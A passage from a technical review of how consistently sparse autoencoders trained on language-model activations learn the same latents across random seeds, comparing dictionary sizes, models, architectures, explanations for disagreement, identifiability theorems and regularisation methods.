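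The difference was consistent enough that GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable latents using only their explanations. After seeing 50 labelled explanations of each kind, without being told what the labels meant, it classified 88 of 100 new ones correctly. Perfect detection scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones, though each score in this experiment came from only 14 passages.

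The legal examples from Pythia are more sophisticated than "words that begin with wr", so the shallowness seen in GPT-2's residual stream may not carry over to Pythia's MLP. In both models, though, an SAE trained from one seed misses some interpretable latents that an SAE trained from another seed would learn. A convincing explanation is also weak evidence that a latent will recur.

### Dictionary size

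Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the number of latents grows. In the blog post, EleutherAI also tried a looser test, in which the encoder and decoder pairings only have to match a latent to the same partner. With 131K latents on Pythia 160M, more than 30% of latents failed this test.

Very small dictionaries learn almost the same features across seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an SAE with 15 latents, trained on sentence-level activations from the reasoning model ORZ-7B. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

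An early post, *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, compared each dictionary trained on a tiny language model with larger ones trained from different starting weights. More than 90% of the latents in a dictionary of 256 had a close match in a larger dictionary, compared with less than 25% in a dictionary of 4,096. The number of latents with a close match still increased with dictionary size, but the number without one increased much more.

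*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports something similar in two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE trained, up to 131,072 latents. So a larger dictionary seems to keep most of the features a smaller one finds, even if a lower share of its latents recur.

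The effect of size is less regular in the experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, who used dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents at three layers of three models. These are their results for the smallest and largest dictionaries:

| Model and layer | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 8.8% |
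| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7% | 43.2% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 42.1% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 10 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 65.3% | 58.8% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56.3% | 48.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

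As dictionary size increased, the stable share fell in seven of the nine cases, though sometimes by very little, and the unstable share rose in only five. The number of stable latents rose in all nine. At layer 7 of GPT-2 it rose from about 7,300 to about 28,300. Even at layer 7 of Pythia, where almost half of the larger dictionary was unstable, it rose from about 8,400 to about 20,700.

The GPT-2 row for layer 7 differs slightly from the main experiment, which found 52.2% stable and 9.8% unstable features in what appears to be the same setting. Differences of a few points between rows therefore mean little. The jump to 46.8% unstable in Pythia is too large to dismiss this way, but it is the only such jump in the table.

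### Model and layer

Paulo and Belrose observed that SAEs trained on smaller models tend to share more features between seeds. But they gave each SAE about the same number of latents per input dimension, so the SAEs for larger models also had more latents. The 30% overlap for Llama could reflect its SAE's 131K latents as much as the size of the model.

With the dictionary size fixed at 16,384 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 56% to 68% of latents were stable in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 42% to 51% in Pythia 160M, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. The two models also differ in training data and architecture, so this doesn't prove that larger models are more consistent, but it is a reason to doubt that model size alone explains the Llama result.

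The effect of depth on overlap varies between models. For Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers and lower overlap in the early layers and the last one. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share generally fell with depth. For the smallest GPT-2 dictionary, it fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. Overlap also depends on which vectors the SAE reconstructs. SAEs trained on MLP outputs overlapped more than those trained on the residual stream in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia.

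### Active latents and training length

TopK SAEs overlap less across seeds as k, the number of latents allowed to be active on each token, increases. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia, and in GPT-2 the share of stable latents fell from 61.9% at k = 32 to 49.9% at k = 80. On Pythia 70M, Lim and colleagues found that after 1 billion tokens, 64.2% of latents were stable at k = 64, 55.7% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256.

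The last figure may reflect a failed training setup more than an effect of seeds. Pythia 70M's activation vectors have 512 entries, so a reconstruction from 256 latents is hardly sparse, and only 21.4% of the latents at k = 256 fired at least 100 times on the test text. But rarely active latents explain only part of the result, because just 16% of the latents that did fire that often were stable.

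Longer training increases agreement between seeds. For the SAEs with k = 64, Lim and colleagues compared latents that matched in both other runs (stable latents) with latents that matched in neither. Stable latents made up 15% of the two groups combined after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion.

Training longer does not remove the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts. The unstable share was already 9.8% in the main experiment, which used 1 billion tokens, so ten times as much training lowered it by less than two percentage points. Much longer runs might lower it further, but the curve gives little reason to expect that.

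### Architecture

Before the seed experiments with TopK, researchers had reasons to think that SAEs were stable. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which two runs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) reported that their training runs were robust to the seed, which determined both the text samples and the starting weights. This is a harder test than changing only the starting weights, and it means that a shared data order cannot explain the agreement.

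The earlier work used smaller dictionaries and ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK, and both could raise agreement. To separate the two effects, Paulo and Belrose compared architectures on GPT-2. They found more overlap between seeds for ReLU and Gated SAEs than for TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates.

Gerasimov and colleagues extended the comparison and also reported how well each SAE reconstructs its input. All the SAEs in this table have 16,384 latents and use layer 7 of GPT-2:

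| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
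| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several values of k.

The ReLU result is consistent with the earlier reports of over 90% overlap. If 81.0% of latents recur in at least 95% of runs and 0.3% recur in at most 5%, any two runs must share between about 78% and 99% of their latents by this matching rule. But the ReLU SAEs also reconstruct less accurately, leaving 16.7% of the variance unexplained with 62 active latents, compared with 10.8% for TopK with 64.

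Someone who cares more about stability than sparsity could allow the ReLU SAE more active latents. With 91, it explains almost as much variance as the TopK SAE does with 32 (0.856 against 0.862), and a much larger share of its latents are stable (76.4% against 61.9%). But a person would have to interpret nearly three times as many active latents on each token.

JumpReLU SAEs fall between ReLU and TopK SAEs in seed stability. In the blog post, EleutherAI guessed that they would behave very much like TopK. But at a variance explained of 0.902, the JumpReLU SAE has about a third as many unstable latents as the TopK SAE (3.8% against 11.8%), and it needs 93 active latents instead of 80. For ReLU and TopK, the SAEs with better reconstruction had fewer stable latents, but the comparison between JumpReLU and TopK shows that reconstruction and stability don't always trade off one for one.

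### Runs that may share starting weights

Ghosh and colleagues used EleutherAI's criterion for shared features, but they compared SAEs trained on different amounts of text with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose with the amount of text for every model and SAE type:

| Model and SAE type | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
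|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia 160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia 160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

The reconstructions had nearly caught up with the reference well before the latents did.

These figures are not reliable measures of seed dependence, because the runs probably started from the same weights. As described, the experiment varied only the amount and selection of data, with no mention of a change of seed. The latents in two of the three example pairs also have identical positions in their SAEs, which suggests shared starting weights. With at least 16,384 latents in each SAE, the chance of this for unrelated pairs is about one in 90 million. One of the two pairs has an average cosine below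 0.2, so the algorithm paired the latents even though they pointed in very different directions. If the runs did share starting weights, SAEs trained from different seeds on the same amounts of text would probably agree less than the table suggests.

All the SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Nikita Balagansky and colleagues reported positive results for matching latents between neighbouring layers, but Paulo and Belrose think these results likely depend on the shared seed. Latents with the same number in neighbouring layers may begin as the same direction. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the two SAEs then train on similar vectors, and the latents could stay close together for that reason alone.

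Paulo and Belrose did not retrain the SAEs to test this. Gerasimov and colleagues later found that in GPT-2, latents that were stable across seeds were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match at the next layer. If these matches came mainly from the starting weights, unstable latents would probably have them too. So at least some of the cross-layer matching is probably real, but anyone who uses Gemma Scope to argue that features persist between layers should repeat the comparison with different seeds.

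### Why the percentages are not directly comparable

Experiments that measure agreement between seeds can report percentages that mean different things. Suppose 50% of a dictionary's latents recur in every run, 30% recur in half of all runs and 20% never recur. Any two runs then share 65% of their features. With three runs, 57.5% of latents are stable by the rule of Lim and colleagues, because a latent that recurs half the time has a one in four chance of matching in both other runs. With 96 runs, only 50% are stable by the rule of Gerasimov and colleagues. With nine runs, about 20% of latents appear in only one.

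Paulo and Belrose's 42% is best compared with the 75% average reappearance probability for GPT-2, which is the share of latents one would expect to match in a single new run. The 52.2% stable share is a stricter measure. The 75% and 42% figures still rest on different matching criteria. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors and let several latents match the same one, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match, which can only lower the result.

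The share of stable latents also depends on which latents are included in the total. At k = 256, Lim and colleagues report 3.4% stable when they divide by all latents and 16% when they divide by latents that fire often enough. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* counts a latent as alive only if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.1. It reports three measures of agreement: the average nearest-neighbour cosine, the share of latents whose nearest-neighbour cosine exceeds 0.7, and the stricter share by EleutherAI's criterion. Song and colleagues report an average cosine, which is not a share of features.

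Finally, Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained all their SAEs on the same text in the same order. This isolates the effect of the starting weights, but Lim and colleagues note that it probably makes the runs easier to match. Two research groups training SAEs for the same model would usually use different text as well as different starting weights. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs trained on five different text distributions and found that pairs shared between 26% and 59% of their features. They studied embedding models, so the range may not apply to the layers of a language model. Even so, groups that train on different text should expect less agreement than in a seed experiment with the same settings.

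## Why runs with different seeds disagree

Ghosh and colleagues proved a theorem about when two training runs must arrive at the same features. It concerns runs that use different amounts of text, but the reasoning also covers runs with different seeds. The theorem needs four conditions:

1. Both runs minimise the same objective, with the same architecture and sparsity rule.
2. There is enough training text for the average loss on it to be close to the average over all such text.
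3. Training gets close to the lowest possible loss.
4. All dictionaries that reach the lowest loss have the same features, apart from their order, and every other dictionary is clearly worse.

Under these conditions each run approaches the same best dictionary, so the runs approach each other. In the seed experiments every run has the same objective and training text, yet the runs disagree. So either training stops short of the lowest loss, or more than one dictionary has that loss. The theorem assumes condition 4 and provides no way to check it on real activations.

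This leaves three explanations, which make different predictions:

- **Training gets stuck.** One best dictionary exists, but runs stop at different places short of it. If so, some runs should have a higher loss than others, and better training should make them agree.
- **Several dictionaries are equally good.** The features are then not identifiable, meaning that the data and the objective do not determine them uniquely. Runs should have the same loss and still differ, and latents that fail to match one by one should together cover the same part of activation space.
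- **The model's structure does not consist of single directions.** It might consist of planes or curves instead, which latents can only approximate piece by piece. Groups of latents should then trace the same shape in every run, but there is no correct list of directions for any run to find.

The last two explanations overlap, because a curve usually has many equally good approximations. They differ on whether a better objective could in principle recover a true list of directions.

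### Training that gets stuck

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the non-convex loss of SAEs. With a convex loss, the average of two solutions is never worse than the two solutions are on average, so there cannot be two separate low points with higher loss between them. The SAE loss breaks this rule even in the earlier example with three latents at 0°, 120° and 240° and k = 1. If the activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, TopK assigns each one to the nearest latent, and the average squared error is 0.29. Listing the same latents in the order 120°, 240°, 0° leaves the error unchanged, but averaging the two sets of weights entry by entry gives latents at 60°, 180° and 300° with half the length, and an error of 0.69.

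The two SAEs in this example have the same features, so non-convexity alone does not make runs disagree, but it does allow training to stop at a poor solution. If the latent at 240° starts with such a low bias that its score is never the highest, TopK never selects it and the reconstruction error never updates it. The other two latents then settle on opposite sides of the circle, with an error of 0.50. Training recipes include measures to prevent this. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues use an auxiliary loss that trains latents that have been inactive for more than 20 batches to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

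TopK adds a further difficulty because its output is discontinuous. In the same example, an activation at 59° goes to the latent at 0° and the SAE outputs (0.52, 0), while an activation at 61° goes to the latent at 120° and the SAE outputs (−0.26, 0.45). A 2° change in the input moves the output by 0.89. Small differences in starting weights can therefore send the same activation to different latents, and each latent then learns from the activations it receives. Paulo and Belrose suggest that this discontinuity may explain why TopK SAEs depend on the seed more than ReLU SAEs do. They also admit that one might have expected different local optima to share more features than they found.

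Like TopK, JumpReLU is discontinuous, but its SAEs fall between ReLU and TopK SAEs in stability, so discontinuity cannot be the whole reason that runs disagree. Gerasimov and colleagues suspect the fixed budget of k active latents, because TopK and BatchTopK, which both have one, are almost equally stable.

Training for longer does not show whether runs disagree because they get stuck. The share of unstable features in GPT-2 levels off above zero, but it would also level off if the runs were permanently stuck. A better test is to start training near a reproducible dictionary and see whether it stays there. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from the features that recurred most often across runs and trained it briefly. Some of its latents moved to directions that recur less often. If the best dictionary consisted only of reproducible features, further training should have kept them.

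### Equally good dictionaries

In the circle example, run A has latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and run B has them at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both runs explain 71% of the variance, the most that three latents can explain with k = 1. Their decoder vectors also span the same plane, but each latent in A is 60° from its nearest neighbours in B, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so every latent in both runs counts as unpaired.

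Rotating all three latents together by any angle leaves the error unchanged, so the data give no reason to prefer either run. More activations, longer training or a better optimiser would not remove this ambiguity. Allowing two active latents would not remove it either, because three directions 120° apart can then represent every point on the circle exactly, with suitable activations, whatever the angle of the first direction.

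In a plane, such an ambiguity often goes unnoticed. If the rotation between two runs is random, the angle from a latent to its nearest neighbour is uniform between 0° and 60°. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to 45.6°, so at that threshold the runs would match 76% of the time. Chance matches are much less likely in higher dimensions. In a ten-dimensional subspace, one random direction has about a 0.8% chance of a cosine of at least 0.7 with a given latent, and 20 random directions have about a 15% chance of including one that does. A set of latents can therefore cover the same subspace in every run even though the individual latents rarely recur.

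### Evidence for shared subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 96 GPT-2 runs, first measuring how much the unstable latents matter. They removed N randomly chosen stable latents from the reconstruction and, separately, 4N unstable ones, repeating this ten times for each value of N. Unstable latents fire less than half as often on average, but because four times as many were removed, the removed unstable latents fired about 1.6 times as often in total as the removed stable ones.

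Removing the unstable latents lowered the variance explained only slightly, substantially less than removing far fewer stable ones. Putting the reconstructions with latents removed back into GPT-2 gave similar results for next-token loss. In another test, each of these reconstructions was rescaled to its original length, to separate the effect of losing particular directions from the effect of losing overall size.

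This result helps explain why the unstable latents vary. If a latent contributes little to the reconstruction, moving it barely changes the loss, so training only weakly constrains where it ends up. This can happen even when dictionaries have slightly different losses, as long as the difference is too small for training to resolve. The experiment can't distinguish such near-ties from a run stuck slightly above the best loss, but in both cases most of the disagreement is among latents that have little effect on the reconstruction.

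The next question was how many dimensions the unstable latents occupy. To measure this, Gerasimov and colleagues used the singular values of a set of decoder vectors, which measure how far the set extends along each of a series of perpendicular axes. If p_i is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of them all, the effective rank is

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

The three latents on the circle have two equal singular values and no others, so p is ½ for each and the effective rank is exactly 2. In GPT-2, where activation vectors have 768 entries, the results for sets of equal size were:

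| Latents | Effective rank divided by 768 | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Recur in at most 1% of runs | 0.587 | 451 |
| Recur in at most 5% of runs | 0.649 | 498 |
| Recur in at least 95% of runs | 0.808 | 621 |
| Recur in at least 99% of runs | 0.804 | 617 |

The unstable sets are consistently smaller in this sense, by 20% to 27%. But 451 dimensions is still far more than the two of a plane, so I would call these sets "lower rank" rather than "low rank".

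The subspaces also carry over from one run to another. Let X_s be the matrix of unstable decoder vectors in run s, and let P_a(r) be the projection onto the r most important axes of the unstable vectors in run a. The share of run s that run a's subspace captures is

$$\frac{\lVert P_a(r)\,X_s \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s \rVert_F^2}$$

where ‖·‖_F² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. In the circle example with r = 2, this share is 100%, even though no latent in one run matches a latent in the other. In GPT-2 the share was close to what run s's own top r axes capture, for unstable as well as stable latents. However, a random subspace of r dimensions already captures r/768 of any set of vectors on average, so a high share means much more when r is small.

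Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors alone. It did almost as well on latents from other runs as on latents from the run it was trained on. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of latents it labels unstable that really are, levelled off at 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the definition of unstable. About a tenth of latents are unstable, so labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.18. So the region where unstable latents lie is reproducible across runs, which would be surprising if they were random leftovers of training.

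### A simulation with known features

To check that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations with 32 entries from a dictionary of 100 known features:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} D \\ UV \end{bmatrix}$$

The 80 rows of D are directions in the full space. The two rows of V span a plane, and U mixes them into 20 more directions in that plane. Each activation is the sum of eight rows of W. TopK SAEs were then trained on these activations from several seeds.

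The SAEs recovered the 80 full-space features almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true features poorly. As in GPT-2, these latents had a lower effective rank than the others, and their subspaces were more similar across seeds than expected by chance. The pattern held across different dimensions of the shared subspace and different numbers of active features.

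In the simulation, unlike in the circle example, rotation within the plane is probably not the only thing that varies between runs. If each run had spread 20 latents over exactly that plane, the gaps between them would have been small, and nearly every latent would have had a close neighbour in every other run. The low reappearance probability suggests that the latents also picked up parts of the full-space features.

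The true directions were still present in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations for which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the contributions of the stable latents, and clustered what remained. The cluster centres matched the true features in the plane much better than the SAE's own latents did, partly because the researchers knew how many features to look for. But when they put the cluster centres into the SAE, kept them fixed and retrained the encoder, the variance explained did not improve, as one would expect if several dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well.

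Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence shows only that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents, not that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. They made their masking and subspace measurements on GPT-2's residual stream. Unstable latents may matter more in Pythia's MLP, where a much larger share of latents fail to recur.

### Features that contain other features

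Concepts often come in hierarchies, and one awkward way SAEs handle these is feature splitting, where a smaller SAE has one latent for a concept and a larger SAE has several for parts of it, such as "algebra" and "geometry" instead of "math". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a case in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs where one latent responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to those that start with a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, since both latents are easy to recognise.

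Feature absorption is more misleading. Suppose an SAE has a general latent for "starts with L" and a specific one for the token "lion". Both should be active on "lion". But the SAE can add the "starts with L" direction to the "lion" latent's output and leave the general latent off. The reconstruction is just as good with one active latent instead of two. Anyone who reads the general latent as a detector of words that start with L would be wrong about "lion".

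Chanin and colleagues traced a case of absorption in Gemma 2 2B. A latent in layer 3 seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to identify the word's first letter. The effect disappeared once they removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent's output. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

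They also reproduced absorption with four artificial features and four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE learned each one perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general one, and they proved that absorption lowers the loss.

Runs could disagree if they absorbed different words. Paulo and Belrose argue that this is not the main cause of seed dependence, because absorption and disagreement do not rise and fall together:

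| Change in training | Absorption | Overlap between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| More latents | Rises | Falls |
| Fewer active latents | Rises | Rises |
| Longer training | Rises | Rises |

Absorption does not seem to be the main cause, because only increasing dictionary size both raises absorption and lowers overlap. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, which confirms the first two entries in the absorption column. The last entry is less certain. Paulo and Belrose take it from a benchmark, but Ghosh and colleagues found no steady trend in absorption as they increased the training data.

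The comparison of active latents is therefore the main evidence, and good evidence, that absorption is not the main cause of the disagreement. It cannot rule out a smaller contribution from absorption, because reducing k also changes other things that affect stability. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of absorption in their MLP SAEs, but they note that the metric was mostly used on residual stream SAEs and may miss absorption in other SAEs.

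Hierarchies can also cause disagreement without full absorption, and the "lion" example shows how. Let g be the direction for "starts with L" and l a perpendicular direction for "lion", both of length 1. Other words that start with L have activation g, and "lion" has g + l. The "lion" latent can write in the direction l + tg for different values of t, as long as the general latent makes up the difference:

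$$g + l = (1 - t)\,g + (l + t g)$$

With decoder vectors scaled to length 1, the activations on "lion" are:

| t | General latent | "Lion" latent | Sum | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 2.62 | 2 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

All four reconstruct both kinds of activation perfectly, so the TopK objective with k = 2 doesn't favor any of them. Full absorption is the case t = 1. If one run learns t = −0.5 and another t = 0.5, their "lion" latents have a decoder cosine of 0.6 and count as unpaired. Their general latents have identical decoder vectors, but these latents also count as unpaired because their encoder vectors have to compensate for t, which gives them a cosine of 0.6.

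An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the activations, which is lowest at t = 1, so every ReLU run would absorb "lion" in the same way. This may partly explain why ReLU SAEs agree more across seeds, and it also means that runs can agree on a dictionary that misrepresents the features. The effect in a real SAE is harder to predict, because a TopK SAE that absorbs "lion" can use the spare latent for something else.

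Peng and colleagues use the same identity with negative t to point out that directions are not strictly unique when one feature always accompanies another. But for t below 1, both latents are still active on exactly the same words.

### Curved structures

Paulo and Belrose mention a more basic possibility, that some features may not be linear and that runs with different seeds approximate them with straight lines in different ways. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They use "manifold" to mean a smooth curve or surface with few dimensions inside a much larger space. They don't claim to have shown that activations meet the strict mathematical definition, and they describe the word as partly convention and partly hope.

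Researchers collected activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed mainly in one concept, such as the day of the week, a temperature, a colour or an age. Nearby values had nearby activations, and the activations formed curved shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week. Moving an activation step by step from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday also changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

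An SAE can represent such a shape in several ways. In compact capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the plane or subspace that contains the shape, and the whole group is active everywhere on it. In shattering, each latent covers one stretch of the curve, as in the circle example with k = 1, where only one latent is active at a time. Dilution lies between these, with many overlapping latents, only some of which are specific to one part of the shape.

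Bhalla and colleagues first trained TopK SAEs on mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents (k = 4). With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with more, they became diluted. The researchers then trained five types of SAE on Llama and found dilution. When they rebuilt each shape from a growing number of latents, the variance explained kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the shape occupies. Along the curve for years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

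This could make runs disagree. One run might cut the circle of weekdays at different points than another, or use a different set of latents to span the same plane. Bhalla and colleagues argue that such decompositions are different but equally valid, so we should expect instability. Their main experiments do not compare seeds, though, so this explanation is plausible but not directly tested.

Their method for finding groups of latents suggests how to test this explanation. They used an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to describe which latents tend to be active together or to exclude each other. Decoder cosines did not reveal which latents belonged to the same shape, because latents that cover different parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. Without labels, the Ising model recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found one for the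 degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. If curved structures cause the disagreement between seeds, the groups from two seeds should trace the same shapes even when their latents do not match.

The unstable latents in GPT-2 do not obviously fit this explanation. Many of them respond to fragments of words, whereas the clearest known shapes represent ordered or cyclical quantities like years and weekdays. Spelling could also have a geometry, but the seed experiments have not shown one.

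### What a guarantee of recovery requires

Sparse coding does have theorems that guarantee a unique answer. Peng and colleagues summarise the classical results and extend them, and the conditions come down to three:

- Every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K directions, each with a positive strength, from a fixed list of M.
- The directions are well separated. No combination of up to 2K of them comes close to cancelling out, so two different sparse descriptions cannot give the same vector.
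- The features occur in rich enough combinations. Every possible set of K features appears in the data, with strengths that vary enough to fill the space those directions span.

Under these conditions, any dictionary of the same size and sparsity that fits the data exactly must have the same features, though possibly in a different order. Peng and colleagues add that a smaller dictionary would have to use at least twice as many features on some inputs to fit the data exactly.

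Real SAEs probably break all three conditions. The GPT-2 SAEs with k = 64 leave about 11% of the variance unexplained, so their fit is not exact, and fitting a circle exactly with one active latent would take infinitely many directions. Features that share a small subspace are not well separated, since among any three directions in a plane, one is a combination of the other two. The data also can't contain every combination of features, because there are more than 10^180 ways to choose 64 features out of 16,384 and the main GPT-2 experiment used a billion tokens. Some combinations, such as "lion" without "starts with L", never occur.

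This does not mean that recovery must fail, because the conditions are sufficient and may be much stricter than necessary. Peng and colleagues also prove a result that tolerates an imperfect fit and a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features. It still assumes that a true list of features exists, that the number of active latents is right, and that training gets within a constant factor of the best possible loss. No two features may occur almost exclusively together. If p_i is how often feature i is active and T(m) is the sum of these frequencies for all features after the m most common, a dictionary with m latents recovers feature i whenever

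$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant C. Common features are therefore safe and rare ones have no guarantee. This fits the finding that stable latents fire more often, although frequency was only a weak predictor of stability in Pythia 70M. The theorem does not give a usable value for C, so it cannot identify which latents in a particular SAE should recur.

For hierarchical features, Peng and colleagues can guarantee only that latents fire on the right inputs, not that their directions are right. If this ambiguity were a major cause of unmatched latents, matching latents by when they fire should find more matches than matching them by their decoder vectors. But in the comparison of dictionary sizes on two embedding models, 59.7% and 66.4% of the smaller SAEs' features had a match in every larger SAE by activity, compared with about 70% by direction. Repeating the comparison across seeds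 on a language model would show whether hierarchies matter more there.

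## Training methods that make runs agree, and what they cost

If many dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well, researchers can make runs agree by changing the training so that fewer dictionaries count as good, or by training several SAEs as usual and combining them. Both methods have drawbacks, usually worse reconstruction, fewer usable latents or more computing time.

### Anchoring decoder vectors to the data

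An ordinary SAE can point its decoder vectors in any direction. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with no negative weights and weights that sum to 1. Learning a weight for each of hundreds of millions of activations would be infeasible, so they group the activations into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster averages instead:

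$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of C is a cluster average, each row of W holds the weights for one latent, and each row of D is the resulting decoder vector. Training adjusts W and Λ but not C. The correction Λ, limited to a small size by δ, lets decoder vectors move slightly outside the range of the data. Fel and colleagues call the version with this correction the relaxed archetypal SAE.

They compared methods on the vision encoder DINOv2, with dictionaries of 2,000 latents. The last column is the average cosine between decoder vectors after Hungarian matching across runs:

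| Method | Variance explained | Average matched cosine |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| Convex matrix factorisation (an older method) | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE is almost as consistent as the older method and explains only 0.2 percentage points less variance than TopK.

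Part of the gain may come from a shared starting point. In Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so each latent starts at the cluster average with the same index. If all runs use the same cluster averages, their decoders start identical whatever the seed. Starting each latent at a randomly chosen cluster average would show how much the shared starting point matters.

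The archetypal dictionary also contains near-duplicates. The largest cosine between two of its latents was 0.973, compared with 0.728 for TopK. The method may not carry over to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from it on text activations, so they left it out of their comparison.

### Changing the loss

Piotr Jedryszek and Oliver Crook, in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a penalty on large weights:

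$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_w\left(\|E\|_F^2 + \|D\|_F^2\right)$$

They also fix every decoder vector at length 1. This makes the last term constant, so the penalty only shrinks the encoder. When a latent contributes little to the reconstruction, little counteracts the shrinking, and most such latents collapse to zero.

On Pythia 70M, the penalty raised the share of live latents that met EleutherAI's strict criterion across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But at k = 40 it also reduced the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose only from about 330 to about 600. Most of the rise in the percentage came from discarding latents that did not match.

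Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a suitable dictionary size, but they did not compare the penalised SAE with an unpenalised one of about 1,700 latents. Their baseline also looks weak, because fewer than 10% of its latents had a decoder match above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues found 64.2% of latents stable on the same model at k = 64 after 1 billion tokens. Longer training might have closed much of the gap without the penalty.

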